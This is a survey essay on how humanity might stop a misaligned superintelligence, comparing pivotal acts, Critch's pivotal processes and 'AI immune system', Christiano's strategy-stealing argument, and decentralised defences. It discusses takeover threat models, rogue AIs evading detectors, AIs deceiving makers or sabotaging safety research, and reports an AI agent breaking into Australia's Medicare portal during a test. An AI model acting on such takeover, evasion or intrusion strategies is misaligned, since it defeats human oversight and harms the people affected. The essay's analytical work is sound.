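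After the discussion, Herd changed his mind and now expected the first people to control such AIs to see the danger and probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough that other governments go along. That's a lot to hope for from people under great pressure, and the Soviet example is some evidence against it.

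### Objections to the act itself

Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts also counts against strong ones. If only a dangerous AI can do the job, its makers must learn to align it before they use it, which nobody knows how to do. He replies that a pivotal act needs much less than perfect alignment. He would accept an AI that completes the task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Arbital's central question about limited AIs is which pivotal act would let designers build an AI that does that one thing and not certain others, because such an AI might be much safer to build.

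That makes the task easier, but the makers would still have to succeed on the first attempt. Because they couldn't train the AI by having it repeatedly burn the world's chips, they would have to train it on safer tasks and trust that its good behaviour carried over. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to manage this, and MIRI (2026) now writes about an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence instead.

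The act might also gain little time. Manufacturers could replace burnt chips, so destroying them once would cause a delay of only a few years. A commenter under Raemon's post answered that the acts Yudkowsky favours let the group extend the delay for as long as it needs. An AI that could melt every chip could presumably melt the replacements. But some of the pressure to hurry might not come from rivals, and Thomas Cederborg called this "internal time pressure" in a 2024 LessWrong post. Even after every competing project had shut down, the people in charge might have to launch a more powerful successor before they understood what goals to give it. Fast emulations of fifty people would help, since they could do centuries of work in a month, provided they could stay sane and keep cooperating through what they would experience as centuries.

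A commenter on Herd's post thought that an AI strong enough for a pivotal act would probably also let one country or company dominate the world, perhaps permanently. The commenter would much rather see many actors with advanced AI in a stable balance. Herd agrees that concentrated power has a bad history, but he doesn't think the balance would last.

Goertzel's answer was to build limits into the AI, but those limits conflict with its job. If most people don't believe that AI is dangerous, a strong majority may well oppose the sabotage of their countries' AI projects. A Nanny forbidden to do what a strong majority opposes would then have to let the projects continue. Without that rule, it might end up at war with the people it was meant to save. A time limit works only if the AI's goals are right, and a promise by its owners to give up power later would mean little, since nobody else would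 be strong enough to enforce it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch adds that even intending a pivotal act harms the group that plans it, and rivals who learn of the plan have a reason to hurry.

Another commenter under Raemon's post rejected the whole approach, because people rarely make complex systems safe through one heroic step. Heroic firefighters might save a nuclear power plant in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from engineers intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that failures do not spread. A defender of pivotal acts replied that people can't use such a general rule to recognise an exception, and that advanced AI is unprecedented. Much depends on whether people would survive the first serious AI accidents, because engineers improved reactors by studying accidents and would need the chance to do the same with AI.

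## The pivotal process: reaching the same result through many institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed dividing the work of a pivotal act among many institutions, which he called a *pivotal process*. He agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs to make a large change to get off a dangerous path, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop every dangerous project by itself. Yudkowsky concludes that making this change requires a powerful AI, while Critch concludes that no single group should attempt it.

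If he is right, people may need much less from AI. A company acting alone has to overpower governments, while governments acting together already have laws, police and armies, and can seize the chips in their own territory. One reader of Critch's work described this as a trade-off, in which the less technical ability a group has, the more political ability it needs. At one extreme, someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need nobody's cooperation. At the other, someone who already ruled the world would not need a superintelligence. Any realistic plan falls between these extremes.

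### The argument for acting alone

Critch had criticised pivotal acts in an earlier post the same year. He had heard dozens of people make roughly the same argument for them, often about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking about as well as people. It has three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
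2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to disable the other projects, for instance with nanotechnology that destroys their chips.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". With the original wording, only the group seems able to stop the other projects, so the third step appears to follow. With Critch's wording, somebody has to stop them, but it could be a regulator, an alliance of states or several companies that have agreed on common rules.

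Critch expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It could demonstrate them to influential outsiders who have no stake in the company and had thought such capabilities impossible or harmless. These people could help to bring in regulation. Critch does not want to leave the work entirely to governments, since companies could give advice and build some of the necessary infrastructure. But he denies that one company has to do all the work or make all the judgements.

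This shows that the third step does not follow from the other two, though it doesn't show that regulation would work. A supporter of pivotal acts can repair the argument by adding that outsiders would not act in time. Critch's plan also depends on companies sharing what they know while there is still time to use it. OpenAI took four weeks to tell the Australian government after finding that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

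### What the intention alone might do

Critch also thinks planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. He has in mind plans to force other projects to shut down. A company might break into rivals' computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flood the public with propaganda against them, or threaten to do such things unless they stop.

A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Critch expects them to struggle to cooperate in good faith with other organisations, which would then avoid the company. He thinks distrust would also spread inside it. As the staff grew and people moved to and from other employers, anyone who questioned the plan might look like a traitor. If the company eventually got a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut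 the company down.

Rivals would also hear of the plan, if only from former employees. They would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, since an operation against a data centre could go wrong and kill people. That would give them reason to hurry and take more risks to build powerful AI first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own. Chief executives might even fear their own developers. Critch suggests that a developer willing to break the law against other companies for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

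Critch offers no cases to support these predictions about how people would behave. The prediction about rivals is the most plausible, because companies and governments do respond to threats. But these harms could be worth accepting if the act were the only way to survive. His objection is therefore much stronger if there is another way to get the same result.

### The AI immune system

Critch's example of such a result is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, would become far more secure. A worldwide network of emitters would also be able to produce electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that disable electronics, without a nuclear explosion. If machines appeared to be running rogue AIs, the emitters would physically shut them down.

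Critch would call this system a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone else, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each put part of it in place. For example, one company might design the emitters and another might manufacture them, while each country decided where to install its own and who could fire them. Software firms would repair their own products. The finished equipment could be identical in both cases. A pivotal process differs from a pivotal act in how many parties bring it about and whether each has authority over its own part.

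Critch considers this safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. If the first country's emitters knocked out a hospital by mistake, other countries could correct the design before installing theirs. He also thinks it would be easier, because a company that contributes one part doesn't alarm everyone else by preparing to remake the world, and doesn't need to recruit people who think like villains.

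He is not opposed to destroying hardware in an emergency. In his earlier post, he said humanity should be able to shut down an AI that had escaped onto the internet, and he preferred pulses to explosives because they do less damage to everything else. He objects to AGI developers planning and building these weapons themselves. He adds that using an AGI for such an attack would be especially risky, because it might be deceiving its makers about its goals.

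Critch claims only that a pivotal process would be safer and more practical than a pivotal act. He does not predict that states and companies would manage to cooperate, or say that the immune system would be enough to make humanity safe. He says it needs many more details and improvements, and asks readers to assume that it would work so that they can consider how people might bring it about.

### Who monitors and who compels

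Yudkowsky replied under Critch's post that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked how secure "way more secure" was, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software to achieve it. He also asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and how citizens could be sure that those in control would stay friendly. He said he chose burning all GPUs as his own example to be frank about how frightening such things are.

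Another commenter tried to separate the claims. According to the commenter, Critch thinks plans far outside what is politically acceptable have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that a process can avoid such plans. Yudkowsky thinks any plan that would work is far outside what is acceptable, and that the immune system seems to be an exception only because Critch left out the unacceptable parts.

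The emitters are a good example of such a part. The commenter anonymousaisafety, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosive warheads. If so, the system would in effect fire a missile at any building that seemed to contain a rogue AI. The commenter asked what it would do if the building were in China or Russia.

False alarms could also be common. If the system checked ten million servers once a day and wrongly flagged one in every million, it would raise ten false alarms a day. If one rogue AI appeared each year, there would be about 3,650 false alarms for each real one. People could review ten alarms a day before anyone fired, but each review would give a real rogue AI more time to copy itself elsewhere.

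Commenters on the post also discussed whether a rogue AI could hack the detector. Anonymousaisafety sketched a design in which a group of computers inspects internet traffic and sends alerts to a central machine that accepts only encrypted messages in a fixed format. Each computer also sends a signal about a hundred times a second, so the central machine would detect if an attack had crashed one. This would make the central machine very hard to attack, but a rogue AI that didn't look suspicious would not need to attack it.

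The other participant in that exchange thought an imprecise detector would either shut down harmless machines or miss dangerous ones, while a precise one would need regular updates to keep up with new kinds of AI. A rogue AI could attack the people and software that supplied those updates. The makers of the detector might therefore need help from an AI nearly as capable as the one they were looking for, in which case part of the claim that only an equal can stop a superintelligence would still hold.

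Yudkowsky's talk of a world dictatorship goes further than his argument supports. Even without a world government, international inspectors already check nuclear material in most countries. But they depend on governments letting them in, and North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. If a single uncontrolled AI project can kill everyone, an agreement that nearly every country keeps may not be enough. The countries that keep it would then have to tolerate a holdout or coerce it. The holdout would probably see an attack on its data centres as an act of war, even if many states launched it together.

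### Whether many small steps are enough

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but did not want people to stop considering pivotal acts. He guessed that something local and distinct would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than melting all GPUs. His example resembled Yudkowsky's brain scan, except that the emulated thinkers would monitor AI projects and intervene before any project became dangerous. He worried that plans with many stages and participants would hide the one step that saved the world, making mistakes harder to spot.

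He also expected the extra steps to cause delays. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks people would have only a few years after the first AGI to prevent disaster, and careful projects would already be slower than careless ones. If careful projects also had to wait for committees, they might finish too late or skip safety work to catch up. He compares this to US regulators' ban on some Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk of harm from the tests themselves, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

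However, Bensinger's objection applies mainly to steps that only careful projects take. A law that binds every project also slows the careless ones, perhaps by more, since they have more to change. Bensinger favours sane ways of slowing the whole field that don't make enemies, but he opposes slowing a careful group that is already building and aligning its AGI.

His point about complexity depends on how the parts fit together. A process with twenty steps that must all succeed has only a 36 per cent chance of working, even if each step has a 95 per cent chance. But five independent measures that each halve the remaining danger reduce it to about 3 per cent of what it was, or to about 6 per cent if one fails entirely. The immune system has parts of both kinds. Better computer security helps wherever somebody installs it, but the emitters are useless unless the detector works, somebody decides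 to fire in time, and the rogue AI has no copies out of reach.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied to Bensinger that thinking in terms of acts leads people to look only for dramatic moves and overlook small shifts that add up. His example was a programme with an 80 per cent chance of getting 20 per cent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If it worked, and each year won over a fifth of those who remained, about two-thirds of developers would take safety seriously after five years, though no single year would be decisive. But a third would still be unconvinced, which would be a serious problem if any one of them could destroy the world.

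Kulveit prefers to look for forces that push many people in the right direction. For instance, if aligned AIs also worked better, companies would have a commercial reason to invest in alignment. He doesn't think this would be enough by itself. Bensinger replied that he had never objected to studying pivotal processes, only to making it shameful to discuss pivotal acts. He argued that people should think about a pivotal act in advance even if there is just a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need one.

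Kulveit and Bensinger each gave the other's approach a 2 to 5 per cent chance. Kulveit was estimating the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution, and Bensinger the chance that a pivotal process would be how humanity is saved, if it is saved at all. Neither derived his figure from data, so the figures are better evidence of how much the two men disagreed than of how likely either approach is to work.

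### Reducing the danger gradually with AI

Critch says little about what aligned AIs would do in a pivotal process. Christiano says more in a 2022 essay on where he agrees and disagrees with Yudkowsky. He thinks aligned AIs could greatly shorten the dangerous period without any single decisive action. They could speed up alignment research and help demonstrate convincingly that misaligned AI is dangerous. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively.

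An AI that appears in a world full of badly secured computers can take over many of them. If aligned AIs have spent the previous two years finding and fixing security flaws, a new AI of the same ability can take over far fewer. Similarly, the first AI able to outperform human traders might make a fortune, but the thousandth would be competing with 999 others. By this reasoning, a misaligned AI needs a much greater advantage to take over a world that already contains many capable AIs than to take over today's world.

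A commenter on the essay pointed out that aligned AIs may have no acceptable way to use up some of these opportunities. A misaligned AI might grow by blackmailing officials or by spreading through other people's machines. An aligned AI whose owners obey the law can't break into those machines itself. It could offer to repair them, but some of the machines' owners would refuse or never reply. If the unrepaired machines were enough for a takeover, somebody would have to secure them without permission, and doing that worldwide would look a lot like a pivotal act.

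In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed a similar approach called "AI for AI safety". He wants people to use AI labour to get better at building AIs safely, judging how dangerous a new system would be, and holding back development when the danger is too great. For example, AIs might run alignment experiments or help governments check that others are keeping an agreement. AI labour also speeds up the development of more capable AIs, so safety work has to keep pace.

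Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AIs are capable enough to help a great deal but still can't overpower people, given the safeguards in place. Suppose that in January AIs become able to do alignment research at ten times the present speed, and in December they become able to overpower people. Eleven months at that speed would produce about nine years' worth of research. If the gap were two weeks, people would get less than five months' worth. One purpose of holding back development is to make the sweet spot last longer.

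The approach can fail even if the period is long. Misaligned AIs might sabotage the safety research people give them, and people might be unable to tell good research from bad. The useful abilities might also arrive after the dangerous ones. A participant in the debate over Christiano's essay stressed that steady progress doesn't rule this out. If AIs gradually become able to kill people in 2030 and to solve alignment in 2032, there is never a time when they can solve alignment but can't yet kill people.

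### Sudden takeoff and slow institutions

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about takeoff. Kulveit compares two graphs, one with a true vertical step and one with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. On the slope, AIs of intermediate danger come between the harmless and the deadly ones. An AI that tries to deceive people and does it badly would appear before one that does it well. Researchers who test every model for deception could catch the clumsy one, learn from it, and show it to people who had doubted that AIs would deceive anyone. With a true step, researchers would get no such warning, and Critch's companies would have nothing frightening to demonstrate until it was too late.

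Bensinger expects something closer to a sudden jump because he regards general intelligence as an invention that either works or doesn't. He argues that a machine that multiplies two-digit and four-digit numbers well can probably multiply three-digit numbers too, since the method is the same. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology have so much in common that an AI able to do excellent research in one could soon do good work in the others. This is a reason to expect an AI's abilities to spread quickly across subjects, but it is weaker evidence that the first such AI would be far better than people at any of them, which a sudden takeover would also require.

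A gradual takeoff does not guarantee safety either. It would give institutions time, but they would have to use that time well. Kulveit thinks people could align almost every individual system and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

Critch expects influential outsiders to change their minds when they see what AIs can do. Bensinger thinks humanity is very far from treating the problem as a serious civilisation would, and that people who keep softening their message to sound normal make this worse. Both could be partly right, because people may take a danger seriously and still respond badly. The reader who described the trade-off between technology and politics thought that a shock such as Covid-19 can change political actors' priorities but doesn't make them any smarter. Someone who already had vaccine factories, trial designs and contacts at the regulator when the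 pandemic began could have got a vaccine approved much sooner. The equivalent for a pivotal process would be to draft laws and train inspectors before a demonstration persuades governments to use them.

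## Many aligned AIs holding a misaligned one in check

Advocates of a pivotal act or a pivotal process want to stop misaligned superintelligences from gaining a foothold. A third camp expects some misaligned AIs to appear whatever anyone does, and thinks people could live with them as they live with criminals and hostile states. On this view, people are safe as long as aligned AIs control most of the world's computers, money and factories. No single aligned AI would have to match a misaligned one, because many aligned AIs together could have comparable power.

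### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano gives the most precise version of this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 parties should on average end up with equal influence. People would then keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

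The assumption in the title is that the groups can keep up. For any plan a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources would need a matching plan that gains about as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. People need this flexibility because, unlike an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, they don't yet know what they want in the long run, so their money, machines and knowledge have to serve many purposes.

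"Stealing" is a term from game theory. Christiano imagines an aligned AI searching for good plans in the same way as its misaligned rival and finding equally good ones, without watching the rival or copying its moves. If a misaligned AI could get rich by designing better batteries, an aligned AI could design them too and pay the profits to its owners.

Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her games, each player chooses an action and the players then divide a prize of fixed size. The rules are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, and knows how the others will play. Taylor proved that it can then expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize.

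Suppose the coalition has 99 per cent of the players. It splits into 99 teams, each as large as the opposing one, and each team independently chooses its actions using the opponent's method. The rules treat all hundred teams alike, so each team, including the opponent, can expect a hundredth of the prize. The 99 teams don't have to coordinate, which is useful because, as Taylor notes, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

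A small majority gets a much weaker guarantee. With 60 per cent of the players, the largest k that fits is 2, so the theorem guarantees only half the prize. A commenter pointed out that no better general guarantee is possible, because in some games a coalition with almost two-thirds of the players can't get more than half. Anyone relying on aligned AIs to outnumber misaligned ones would therefore want a very large majority.

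Taylor saw a major problem in applying her theorem to the real world, where the best action depends on a player's situation. A misaligned AI that manages a chip company's deliveries could divert some of the chips, but an aligned AI that runs a hospital's records has no deliveries to divert. The aligned AI would have to copy the way its rival turns a situation into a plan, and Taylor thought it was unclear how to infer that from the rival's behaviour. Christiano avoids part of this problem by having the aligned AI find its own plans, but then it has to be as good at finding them as its rival.

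### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail, and he thinks the most important is that people might not know how to align AI. If they can build clever AIs but can't make them pursue human goals, the 99 groups have no aligned AIs to compete with the misaligned one.

Even if people can align AIs, aligned ones may cost more to build or run, for instance because they avoid risky actions and wait for approval, so their resources may grow more slowly. Suppose a misaligned AI starts with 1 per cent of all resources and doubles what it has every month. If the aligned AIs take two months to double theirs, the misaligned AI catches up with all of them together in a little over thirteen months. If they take only 5 per cent longer than the misaligned AI to double, it needs more than eleven years to catch up. A small difference in growth rates might leave time to find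 a remedy, but a large one would soon end even a 99 to 1 lead.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a similar competition mathematically. Aligned AIs leave some of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and therefore grow faster. If any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned and nobody punishes it, the share left for humans eventually falls to a low baseline. Well-aligned AIs, however many there are, can prevent this only by penalising misaligned AIs by at least as much as those AIs save by leaving humans nothing.

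Suppose aligned AIs leave people a tenth of their resources, while misaligned AIs keep that tenth for themselves. If monitors catch half of all misaligned AIs and confiscate half of what those AIs own, the average penalty is 25 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent misaligned AIs save. But if the monitors come from the AI population, there are fewer honest ones as misalignment spreads. Once 60 per cent of the AIs are misaligned, the average penalty has fallen to 10 per cent, and beyond that point misaligned AIs grow faster than aligned ones. In this model, aligned AIs can keep misaligned ones rare indefinitely if there are only a few to begin with, but can't recover control after losing too much of the population.

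People are also easier to harm than software. A misaligned AI could release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on, and the defenders could not retaliate the same way, because a plague doesn't hurt software. Christiano notes that AIs depend on complicated infrastructure, which might be an even greater weakness. But an AI with backups in many places can survive losing some of its machines, while the defenders have failed if the people they serve are dead. The defenders might have to use much of their advantage to provide shelters, vaccines and food stores.

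An attacker could also threaten to destroy what the defenders want to preserve. In Christiano's example, agents with 1 per cent of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy because it has no equivalent threat. In a comment on the post, Lukas Finnveden said Taylor's argument fails here because it assumes that the prize has a fixed size, so nobody can destroy it. Wei Dai, another commenter, added that some people might deliberately build an AI to kill everyone, for example to end all suffering, and that such an AI would have no use for a bargain. Christiano agreed that those who want an empty universe have an advantage.

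Wei Dai's main objection was that aligned AIs depend on their users. A misaligned AI can plan for one fixed goal, while an aligned one has to serve people who change their minds, misjudge what is valuable and can't follow complicated plans. He compared this to a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person may know that the program is getting into better positions, but can't do the same without letting a program of their own choose every move simply to win.

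Christiano replied that people could give their AIs broad orders, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than specific ones, such as starting a car company. The AI could then choose the means, provided it avoided harm that the user would consider serious. This answers much of the chess objection, since the user no longer picks the moves. But the user then has to trust an AI whose plans he can't follow. A hostile AI could also influence the user directly. If it changed what the user wants, it would also change the goal of an AI that pursues whatever its user wants.

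The 99 groups would also have trouble working together. Several misaligned AIs might have goals simple enough to write down and combine into an exact compromise, and could then act as one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that copies of a misaligned system may share information and coordinate much more effectively than human groups. Christiano thought people could manage well enough, for instance by holding lotteries to concentrate influence in fewer hands or by sharing what they gained together. The governments and companies that own the defending AIs would have to accept such arrangements with rivals, which may be harder than designing them.

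People also want things other than influence over the distant future. Christiano supposes that they devote a tenth of their resources to it, while a misaligned AI devotes everything. If the AI holds 1 per cent of all resources, people would spend only 9.9 per cent on this influence, so the AI would end up with about 9 per cent of it instead of 1. That is a one-time loss, and Christiano suggests that the majority could recover some of it through taxes.

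He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough for people to act as if it were. He also notes that a large majority doesn't have to limit itself to copying a minority, since it can also stop the minority from doing something harmful. Most readers who recorded an opinion disagreed that the assumption was close enough. They were a self-selected group with an interest in the subject. The post asked them to estimate the chance that the assumption was a good enough approximation, and the median of 23 answers was 28 per cent. Only four readers gave more than 50 per cent.

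Their doubts seem justified if the attacker is willing to kill. Copying its strategy can secure the defenders a share of wealth or territory, but it doesn't ensure that they survive. If the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the defenders face that risk even if they control 99 per cent of the factories. To be safe, they would have to stop the attacker, and strategy-stealing shows only that they would have plenty of resources to try.

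### Defences built in advance

The majority would have a better chance of stopping an attacker if it had prepared. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people could prepare using AI with superintelligent abilities before any superintelligent agent exists. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many *services*. A translation service, for example, might draw on more knowledge of history, physics and psychology than any human translator has, and still only translate text. Developing new services would itself be a service, so AI could greatly speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself.

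Drexler argues that building a self-improving agent would require tools that automate AI research, and that those tools would first speed up everyone else's research. By the time a superintelligent agent with its own goals appeared, companies and governments could already have AI services of similar ability, and could have used them to strengthen their defences while no superintelligent opponent was trying to stop them. He concludes that strong enough defences could constrain such an agent, so that it need not threaten world stability. He acknowledges that his brief analysis leaves questions unexplored, and that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

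In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of his report, Drexler judged that his general model fitted current AI quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated. Events in 2026 fit the model less well in one respect, because AI agents that pursue tasks on their own came into use before the defences he hoped for. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was far from superintelligent, yet the government's systems failed to detect it. This doesn't refute Drexler's claim, which is about much stronger AI, but it shows that defenders can have useful tools and still not install them in time.

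Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), also want many systems instead of one guardian. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, organisations and machines that mostly deal with one another voluntarily. They think its lack of a single goal keeps it safe, because nobody can impose one goal on everyone else. They would add advanced AIs with different owners and purposes to this network, so that the AIs check one another as companies and governments do now.

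They direct one argument at people who want to give the first powerful AI the right goals. They say that anyone who can control an AI well enough to do that can also prevent it from taking over, and could spread the technology widely instead. That would avoid having to settle what humanity ultimately wants, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years. The argument is persuasive about an AI whose makers control it, but it doesn't help against one that has already escaped control.

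Peterson and colleagues argue that the network is stable, since it has survived the rise of huge corporations and states, which can do far more than any individual. But civilisation has never had to survive powerful organisations that could do without people. Corporations and states consist of people. They need their employees and citizens alive, and on some tasks they can work no faster than a human being, as the paper concedes.

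Peterson and colleagues think the network can hold only if its computers are secure, because AIs will find and exploit whatever flaws remain. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One of them, capability-based security, gives each program access only to what it has specific permission to use, so an attacker who takes over one program doesn't get the whole machine. Peterson and colleagues' best example of secure software is seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security, which assumes that the hardware behaves as described. seL4 withstood a full-scale test attack that no other software had withstood.

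The obstacle is that a software industry worth trillions of dollars runs on insecure foundations. A small company gains little from unusual security while attackers concentrate on larger targets. By the time it is large, it can afford to manage the damage instead of fixing the cause. Peterson and colleagues propose growing secure systems inside the existing ones until the secure systems can replace them, much as cities make old buildings safer against earthquakes whenever the owners renovate. That could work over decades, but Peterson and colleagues doubt that a crisis would speed it up, because frightened organisations tend to spend more on the methods they already use.

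Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is more confident. He argues that anyone who built a dangerous AI would face better AIs in the hands of larger and better-funded groups. He therefore wants the technology to be widely available. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He thinks restricting access to AI for security reasons would leave a few companies in control of everyone's information.

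LeCun has some experience of AI as a defence. Meta used it to find hate speech on Facebook, and in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he strongly defended its effectiveness against critics. A filter that catches 99 per cent of hateful posts leaves users much better off, because each missed post does limited harm. A defence against attacks that could each kill millions of people would have to be far better than that, however rich the defenders were.

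### When the attacker comes first

Suppose the AI in the data-centre example escapes when no other system matches its ability and other developers are still months away from an aligned AI that could. People would own nearly all the world's resources, but the many aligned AIs meant to defend against it wouldn't exist yet.

LeCun doesn't expect any one AI to get so far ahead of the others that it can simply take over. According to the software company Lokad, which agrees with him, he argues that the doomsday scenario depends on such a lead, and that AI instead improves gradually and in many separate respects. If he is right, similar systems should always be close behind the leader. But we can't infer from gradual progress across the whole field how far ahead one company can get.

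Drexler's report concedes that such a lead could arise if one group's private tools drove steeply accelerating progress, opening wide gaps between competitors and concentrating ability in the leader. His prepared world depends on people having time to build defences unopposed, but an escaped AI could sabotage that work or hide while it was unfinished. *Drexler on AI Risk* raises a similar objection to his view that fear of being stopped will keep powerful actors from trying to take over the world. If AI develops unevenly, the leading actor may have little to fear. The post compares a world full of AI services to water heated past its boiling point, which can stay calm for a while but may boil violently once a bubble forms.

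Christiano's argument starts from a point where people already control 99 per cent of resources and can use aligned AI. The researcher Rohin Shah found it plausible that they would then keep their share, but was unsure how they would get it in the first place. He usually worries about cases where people fail to solve alignment and deploy misaligned AIs anyway, and he expects those AIs to end up with most of the resources.

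Aligned AIs may still be able to hold a misaligned one in check if they arrive some time after it escapes. Suppose the escaped AI begins with a ten-thousandth of the world's resources and doubles its share every month. After six months it has 0.64 per cent, so if aligned AIs of equal ability arrived then, people would still have more than the 99 per cent Christiano assumes. After twelve months it has about 41 per cent. People would still have a majority, but in Taylor's games a majority of that size guarantees only half the prize. This all assumes that the AI spends the interval accumulating resources, and the size of its share would hardly matter if it used the first six months to prepare a plague.

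Securing computers would slow the attacker's growth by leaving it fewer to take over. In the example above, if better security meant that the escaped AI's share doubled every two months instead of every month, the share would be 0.64 per cent after a year instead of 41 per cent. Security is the strongest part of the decentralised approach in this case, because people can secure computers before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence.

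The rest of that approach is weaker. Peterson and colleagues agree that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one, yet their plan for it assumes that people can still constrain the first AI. They also see a danger among the defenders. They want all parties to a shared defence against nanotechnology weapons to deploy it at the same time, because a party that was ready early might strike first, and others might attack out of fear that it would. They offer no simple answer to this problem, and governments hurrying to deploy defending AIs after an escape could face it too.

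Defenders assembled in a hurry would also be less varied, because the quickest way to get many capable AIs is to run copies of one that already works. Drexler's safeguards rely on diverse systems that compete with and check one another, but a commenter in *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* objected that all copies of ChatGPT are identical. If 99 groups all ran the same model, an attacker that could deceive one copy could probably deceive the rest. And if the only model good enough were the one that had just escaped, its copies might share its goals and side with it.

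## The case that people and ordinary institutions can defend themselves

A fourth camp wants defences that don't depend on a powerful AI staying loyal, because a defending AI that sided with the attacker would be worse than none. Its members think people overrate intelligence when they claim that only an equally powerful AI can stop a superintelligence. A misaligned AI would also need money, machines, access and time, and people can make all of these hard to get.

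### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the most detailed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the danger depends not on intelligence but on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI is another such tool, so there is no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

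They argue that chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program, is a weak counterexample because it rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks do. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account of loss of control, AI first gains power by becoming more capable, and people then lose control of it. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to align the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step, for instance by giving an AI only the access its task requires. They also expect companies to test AIs on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop,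 its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

A deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining the system's internals and using other AIs to detect it. But an AI may misbehave before anyone has decided to trust it. The OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal during an internal test, before anyone had given it a real job.

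For such cases they rely on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The same security that protects a power station from criminals would help protect it from an escaped AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted hands, because if a society depends on one model, that model's flaws put the whole society at risk. Relying on a single guardian AI would be an extreme case of this dependence.

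None of this shows that people could beat a misaligned superintelligence, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that one will not arise. They reject a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. Someone could accept that and still believe that only an AI of comparable power could stop a misaligned superintelligence if one did arise. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they admit that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

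### A hundred days of thought and a hundred days of work

They expect AI to gain power slowly because much of the work happens outside the computer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly practicing and learning from the data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

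Suppose a project needs 100 days of thinking and then 100 days of physical work, such as building equipment and waiting for cultures to grow. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person finishes the thinking in about 14 minutes, but the physical work still takes 100 days, so the total only falls from 200 days to just over 100. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would save less than 15 more minutes.

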